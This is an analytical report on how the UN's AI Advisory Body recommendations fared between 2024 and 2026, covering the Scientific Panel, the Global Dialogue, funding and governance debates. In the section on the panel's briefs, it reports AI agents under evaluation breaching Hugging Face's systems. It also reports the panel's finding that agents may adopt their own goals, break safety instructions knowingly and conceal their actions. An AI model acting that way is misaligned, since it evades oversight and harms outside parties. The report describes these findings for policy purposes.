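- receive and investigate reports of incidents and misuse;
- verify that states comply with their international obligations;
- coordinate accountability, emergency responses and remedies after safety incidents;
- promote international cooperation on peaceful uses of AI.

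The members defined the functions more clearly than the thresholds. They attached no measurement to any threshold and assigned nobody to decide when AI had crossed one. They suggested that the proposed scientific panel could commission research on the question for its quarterly digests, but they had designed those digests to cover AI's uses for the SDGs. They made risk thresholds an early topic for the policy dialogue and left Member States to decide whether to start a formal process.

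Governments could therefore disagree indefinitely about whether the moment had come. On a loose reading, it had come before the final report appeared, since the members wrote that nobody understood AI well enough to control its outputs fully. The evidence has become more worrying since then. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. The UN's Scientific Panel had issued a brief on loss of control that September, but neither document triggers any action under the Advisory Body's scheme.

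*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a more definite threshold, in a treaty that would require strict oversight of AI development above a set amount of compute. A network of national safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of developers' information security and management practices. Auditors can measure compute, although it is a crude proxy for danger and better methods could let developers build dangerous systems below the threshold.

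### The debate over the decision

The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) said the members had "held back" from proposing a powerful global body. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy and a member, defended the decision at the launch, telling reporters that an agency was unnecessary for now, "but it's not saying that we would never need something like that", ABC News reported. Viveros Álvarez put more emphasis on keeping the option open, telling Silicon Republic that "plans for such an organisation should continue to be discussed".

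People who expect a catastrophe find this much too slow. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, wrote that the default course of AI development has a high likelihood of catastrophe, including human extinction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long worried about losing control of AI. If they are right, governments that wait for signs of superintelligence before starting talks might be too late to stop it. The members did not try to rebut this view, and wrote that they did not know which future was more likely. But uncertainty about extinction is a reason to prepare for it as well as not to overreact.

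*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes addressing the lack of treaty obligations by having governments quickly agree on a treaty with shared objectives and principles, then add protocols on urgent problems, including one on global safety and security. Global Partners Digital dismissed the final report as more of a "plug-in" than an ambitious intervention. It wanted the UN to build its capacity to monitor risks and harmonise standards before helping countries gain access to AI.

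Stronger institutions carry their own risks. Even GGI's *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, which sketches an agency for AI with broadly human-level abilities, warns about centralised power and describes its design as an idealised scenario. Other critics worried less about the size of the institution than about companies escaping responsibility. In *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, a response to the interim report, Bryson (2024) urged the members to assign legal and moral agency consistently to the people who develop, deploy or use AI. Assaad objected in Asia Times that talk of AI evolving by itself gives the industry a scapegoat. Assaad's warning about language is fair, but it is not an argument against an agency, which could hold developers responsible for systems they can't control.

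On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for stronger international oversight of AI, warning that it might soon improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), humans would be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check how developers manage those risks, and AI would serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. This covers some of the monitoring that the Advisory Body had reserved for a possible agency, but the announcement includes no new institution, treaty or penalty. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan's success depends on the United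 States and China, and Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations and a very tight timetable. The G20 already has a text, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina in September, that presents AI mainly as a source of productivity and growth. Britain has put the international agreement ahead of a dedicated domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so slow talks could delay both.

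## What governments and the UN did with the recommendations, September 2024 to December 2026

Member States adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its final report. In the compact, they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, the first two of the body's seven recommendations. Their negotiators had already been working on both ideas since the spring.

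The first draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, dated 1 April 2024, already contained commitments to "establish, under the auspices of the UN, an International Scientific Panel on AI" and to "initiate an annual global dialogue on AI governance". It also had a rough counterpart to each of the other five recommendations.

| Recommendation | Compact draft, April 2024 | Final report, September 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
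|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Reports every six months | 30–50 experts, annual report | 40 experts, annual report |
| Policy dialogue | Once a year | Twice a year | Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027 |
| Standards exchange | Appeal to standards bodies to cooperate | Shared register of definitions and standards | Unclear |
| Capacity network | Partnerships for training and sharing | Linked training centres | Launched in July 2026, still organising itself |
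| Global fund | $100 million at launch | $350 million to $1 billion a year | Target of $3 billion, no known pledges |
| Data framework | Talks on common definitions and standards | Talks on training data and model contracts | Unclear |
| AI office | Office for all digital technology | Small office for AI | Office for all digital technology |

The draft of the Compact was written more than five months before the final report, so its source was probably the interim report. The draft said that international governance should promote scientific consensus, compatible rules, harmonised standards and risk management, capacity-building and the sharing of benefits. These are the interim report's first five functions, in the same order. The six-monthly reports match too. However, the interim report had put off choosing institutions, so the dialogue, the fund and the office may owe more to diplomats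 and UN staff. Drafts of the Compact may even have influenced the final report, since the Advisory Body's members could read them before they finished it. Minkara, on a page of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel "the direct product of a recommendation" by the Advisory Body, but the dates don't support so direct a link.

Negotiators changed the AI commitments several times over the summer. In one revision, they extended the panel's remit to other emerging technologies and turned the dialogue into an "International Contact Group", according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*. In the next, they reversed both changes and dropped the panel's task of helping develop common definitions of AI, according to Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available*.

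The proposal for a global fund was weakened the most. The April draft of the Compact had asked Guterres to set one up. In the adopted clause, which appears on the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page, governments asked him only for "innovative voluntary financing options" that would "take into account" the Advisory Body's recommendations on a global fund. This is the clearest trace of the final report in the Compact. The report had come out only three days before the Compact was adopted, so the negotiators evidently knew in advance what it would recommend.

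### Resolution 79/325

The Compact did not specify who would sit on the panel or how the dialogue would work. Costa Rica and Spain led negotiations on both from January 2025, and governments discussed the first full draft at least five times that spring, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Hi-Network's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) reported that this draft split the panel into a committee of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and a second body of 40. Governments eventually agreed on one panel of 40.

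Governments argued mostly about their own role in the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, described the dispute in June 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose formal link through which governments could give the panel administrative guidance. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Governments could not agree on detailed rules of procedure, so they adopted a vague resolution that left most of them out.

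The General Assembly passed resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The United States did not force a vote on it, though it did that morning on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still wanted robust capacity-building and a meaningful part in AI processes, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

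The Scientific Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They synthesise existing research in an annual report and can publish shorter thematic briefs in between. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can present evidence but not tell governments what to do. The reports also cannot cover military AI, including autonomous weapons, the subject on which the Advisory Body had taken its firmest position. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that negotiators made this limit explicit in June 2025.

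The resolution gave the Global Dialogue a looser purpose. Governments and other participants would "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. This stated purpose does not mention the voluntary reports of serious incidents that the Advisory Body had wanted governments to make there.

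### The vote on the members

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres proposed a list of 40, and the United States demanded a recorded vote on it. The Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 Member States did not vote.

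American opposition had hardened since 2024, when the Biden administration called new UN mechanisms for AI premature. The Trump administration's delegate now described the panel and the dialogue as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The delegate also objected to any UN attempt to "regulate or stifle" a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so this objection was about what the panel might lead to.

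Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that a vote had been held and repeated the group's call for the fair inclusion of developing countries. China's delegate asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". The European Union's members and 15 other countries stressed scientific independence instead. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying the expert helped to manage a leading Russian state bank. Britain asked the panel's members to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish them. All these positions are in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

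### The Scientific Panel's first two publications

The panel met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and gathered in person in Madrid in April. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Bengio's double role should help the panel avoid duplicating the earlier report, but it also means one scientist has led both of the main international assessments of AI.

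The members published a preliminary report on 1 July, four months after that first meeting. They warned mainly that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. They also said that governments need good evidence before they act, but may be too late if they wait for it to become clear. The Advisory Body had the same worry in 2024.

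*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the panel's more specific findings. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. The length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. The panel also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health harms. According to the same article, the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising the evidence. Bengio warned that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

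The panel's first thematic brief, on 21 September, was about loss of control, which the members define as a situation where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The brief concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

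In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons. The first was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The second, which they considered more serious, was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If that is right, better security alone will not be enough, because future agents may learn to plan around it. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

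The brief shows that the panel can respond within months, as the Advisory Body wanted when it proposed ad hoc reports on new risks. But Oweke points out that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel released this one as an unedited advance version, in time for world leaders' annual meeting in New York.

### Independence and accountability

Oweke mainly argues that a scientific panel needs credibility with scientists and legitimacy with governments, and that too much of one can destroy the other. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity handle this by letting governments help choose the questions and approve the summaries. Governments have neither role in the AI panel and, unlike the member states of the two older bodies, did not write its rules on conflicts of interest.

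Those rules matter because four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. A week after the preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had still not settled how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Virginia Dignum had been a member of the Advisory Body, so the objection came partly from an insider. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

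The panel's press office says that UN staff do not direct its scientific work and that its findings need no UN approval. This addresses concerns about interference from the UN, but not from companies and donors. Ties to funders do not prove that anyone softened a finding, and the brief on the OpenAI incident was unflattering to the company. Still, the easiest way to settle the matter would be to publish rules on who must disclose what and who must step aside.

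In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of how people talk about AI, objected to the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU's AI Act restored only the second. The panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of objectives, designers or people. Salvaggio argued that governments will carry this omission into their policies. Joanna Bryson had made a similar complaint about the interim report.

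"Erases" is too strong, because the panel's members also wrote, as Salvaggio acknowledged, that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. The panel also has a good reason to avoid the OECD's original wording, since the September brief is about agents pursuing goals that nobody gave them. But institutions do borrow each other's definitions, as the EU did from the OECD. The panel could answer most of the objection in its next report by adding that people design, train and deploy these systems, which is true whatever goals the systems end up with.

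### The Geneva dialogue

The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, with El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN as co-chairs. Delegations from 163 countries took part over two days, with more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reported more than 170 countries and 4,200 people in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. Even the lower figure is a large improvement in representation over the seven AI initiatives outside the UN. The Advisory Body counted only 75 countries that had taken part in any of them.

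Participants disagreed on priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that, in more than 1,500 written submissions sent before the meeting, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. This is a problem for anyone hoping the dialogue will lead to stricter oversight, because only governments can agree to it.

The main product was a summary by the co-chairs, not a negotiated agreement. It includes calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, and for helping developing countries to build and govern AI as well as use it. In a statement, the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, asked for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress" (South Centre, 2026). *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres announced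 several initiatives of his own, including a pledge on child safety and a project on AI's environmental transparency.

The United States sent a White House adviser who talked about adoption and economic growth. China supported AI governance within the UN but was also building a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in Shanghai later that month. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and that the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Governments will review the Global Digital Compact at the same time and could extend the Dialogue then.

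### The other five recommendations

The capacity network has made the most progress of the remaining five. In 2025, Guterres invited Member States to offer centres, and Saudi Arabia and Kenya started the project, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). The network launched in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with universities, research centres and civil society groups from more than 20 countries. Members are meant to pool expertise, computing capacity, data, models and training materials. HIIG (2026), a Berlin research institute and the network's first German member, described it as still in an early phase of setting up its structures and rules. It is too soon to tell how much computing power the members will share.

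The AI office that the Advisory Body proposed exists in a different form, as the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. This office grew out of the technology envoy's office, and Amandeep Singh Gill still leads it. It covers far more than AI. It coordinates the Scientific Panel's secretariat with staff from UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency, much as the Advisory Body had proposed that other agencies lend staff. Oweke wrote that governments did not want to give the office this job alone, partly because UN agencies compete for mandates and donors' money.

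It is unclear what happened to the standards exchange. The Compact calls only for standards organisations to cooperate on AI, not for a shared register, and the exchange is not among the initiatives that Hickok and colleagues say Guterres announced in Geneva. Negotiators added a new intergovernmental process on data governance in the Compact's first revision, but it is unclear whether later talks have taken up the Advisory Body's data framework proposals on records of training data, model contracts or data trusts.

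In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres proposed an initial $1 billion to $3 billion for the fund, to help the least prepared countries over two to four years. That is $250 million to $1.5 billion a year, a wider range than the Advisory Body's but around the same size. The money would pay for a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models in each country, and a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

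Guterres suggested that large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the top rate, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions. He compared the idea to an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but that is a weak precedent for a voluntary scheme. His other options included issuing bonds backed by donors' future payments and cancelling countries' debts if they spend the money on AI capacity instead.

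At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a $3 billion target for a global AI fund and called it a small price, UN News (2026) reported. In July he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. There were no known pledges by early December. Guterres leaves office at the end of the month, so raising the money will fall to his successor.
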